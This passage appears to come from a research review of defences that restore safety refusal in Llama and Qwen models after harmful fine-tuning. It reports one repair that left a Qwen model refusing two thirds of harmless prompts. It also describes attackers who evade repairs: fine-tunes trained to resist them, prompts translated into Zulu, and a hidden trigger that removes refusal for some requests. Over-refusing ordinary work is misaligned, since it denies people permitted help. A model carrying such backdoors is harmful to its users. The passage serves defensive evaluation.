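A repair can work even when all the fine-tuning data is harmful, if the attacker hasn't planned for the repair. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 1,000 examples that were 30% to 100% harmful. Without a repair, 29% to 37% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. SLDR, which retrains two layers after fine-tuning, reduced this to 0.4% or less.

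Zhang and colleagues also tested the repair that uses a single safety example, which left 5% to 8% of answers unsafe. In models fine-tuned on 10% harmful data, it did worse than no repair on three other sets of harmful prompts. On one of these, DirectHarm4, 22.5% of answers were unsafe after the repair, compared with 15.8% without it. The original paper on the single-example method reported much better results, but Zhang and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own method. An independent comparison would be more convincing than either set of results.

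SLDR helped much less with disguised requests. When harmful prompts were translated into Zulu, 61.5% of answers were unsafe with SLDR, compared with 66.8% without a repair. The aligned checkpoint may also answer many of these prompts, so the unsafe answers may not reflect lost refusal.

Lee and colleagues tested a repair against attackers who expect it. The repair, which removes the two largest singular directions of a fine-tuning update, had restored most refusals after short, ordinary training. It restored none in Llama models trained specifically to resist it, and 94% to 98% of their answers were still unsafe. A different attempt to defeat the repair was less successful, and the repair brought refusal back to between 72% and 94%.

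The successful attacker had prepared for only one repair, and shrinking the whole update to 8% of its norm still restored refusal. Such a large reduction would probably also remove much of any useful skill the update had added.

Lee and colleagues also built a detector to predict when removing the two directions would fail. It uses the update's singular values, and they set its threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama, allowing at most 5% false alarms. The detector flagged only three of the 14 harmful fine-tunes on which the repair failed. All three came from the attacker who had defeated the repair. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes, where nobody had tried to resist the repair.

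### Five checks for a single-layer scan

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defence that depends on locating safety in a model, all of which can be applied to a single-layer scan.

1. Tell the attacker. A fair test includes someone who knows that the defender will scan the layers and restore the best one. Nobody has published such a test. The obvious weakness is damage that persists in other layers after one is restored. A reverse scan might reveal it, but the repair would then have to cover several layers.

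2. Report a range. The Llama freeze worked with five harmful examples and failed with 100, so a test at only one of those amounts would have been misleading. Researchers should repeat the scan on models with different amounts of harmful data and different lengths of training, and report where restoration stops working. The 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues show how much a defence can weaken when the attacker simply keeps training.

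3. Score the benign set. Without an over-refusal test, the repair that made a Qwen model refuse two thirds of harmless prompts would have looked almost perfect. In a scan, at least the leading layers need this test.

4. Clear a matched null. The repair has to beat a control that changes the model by the same amount without relying on the chosen location. For a single layer, the shrinking control does this. Restoring other layers with updates of similar size is another option, and the scan already includes many of these. Either comparison should use new prompts.

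5. Give the defender an observable. The defender needs a measurement that shows when the repair has failed. A scan does better here than the detector because it measures refusal directly. In fact, Lee and colleagues identified the 14 failures by testing the repaired models on 50 harmful prompts. But a scan can only find damage that its prompts reveal. If the training removed refusal only for requests containing a hidden trigger, the model could pass every test and still answer those requests.
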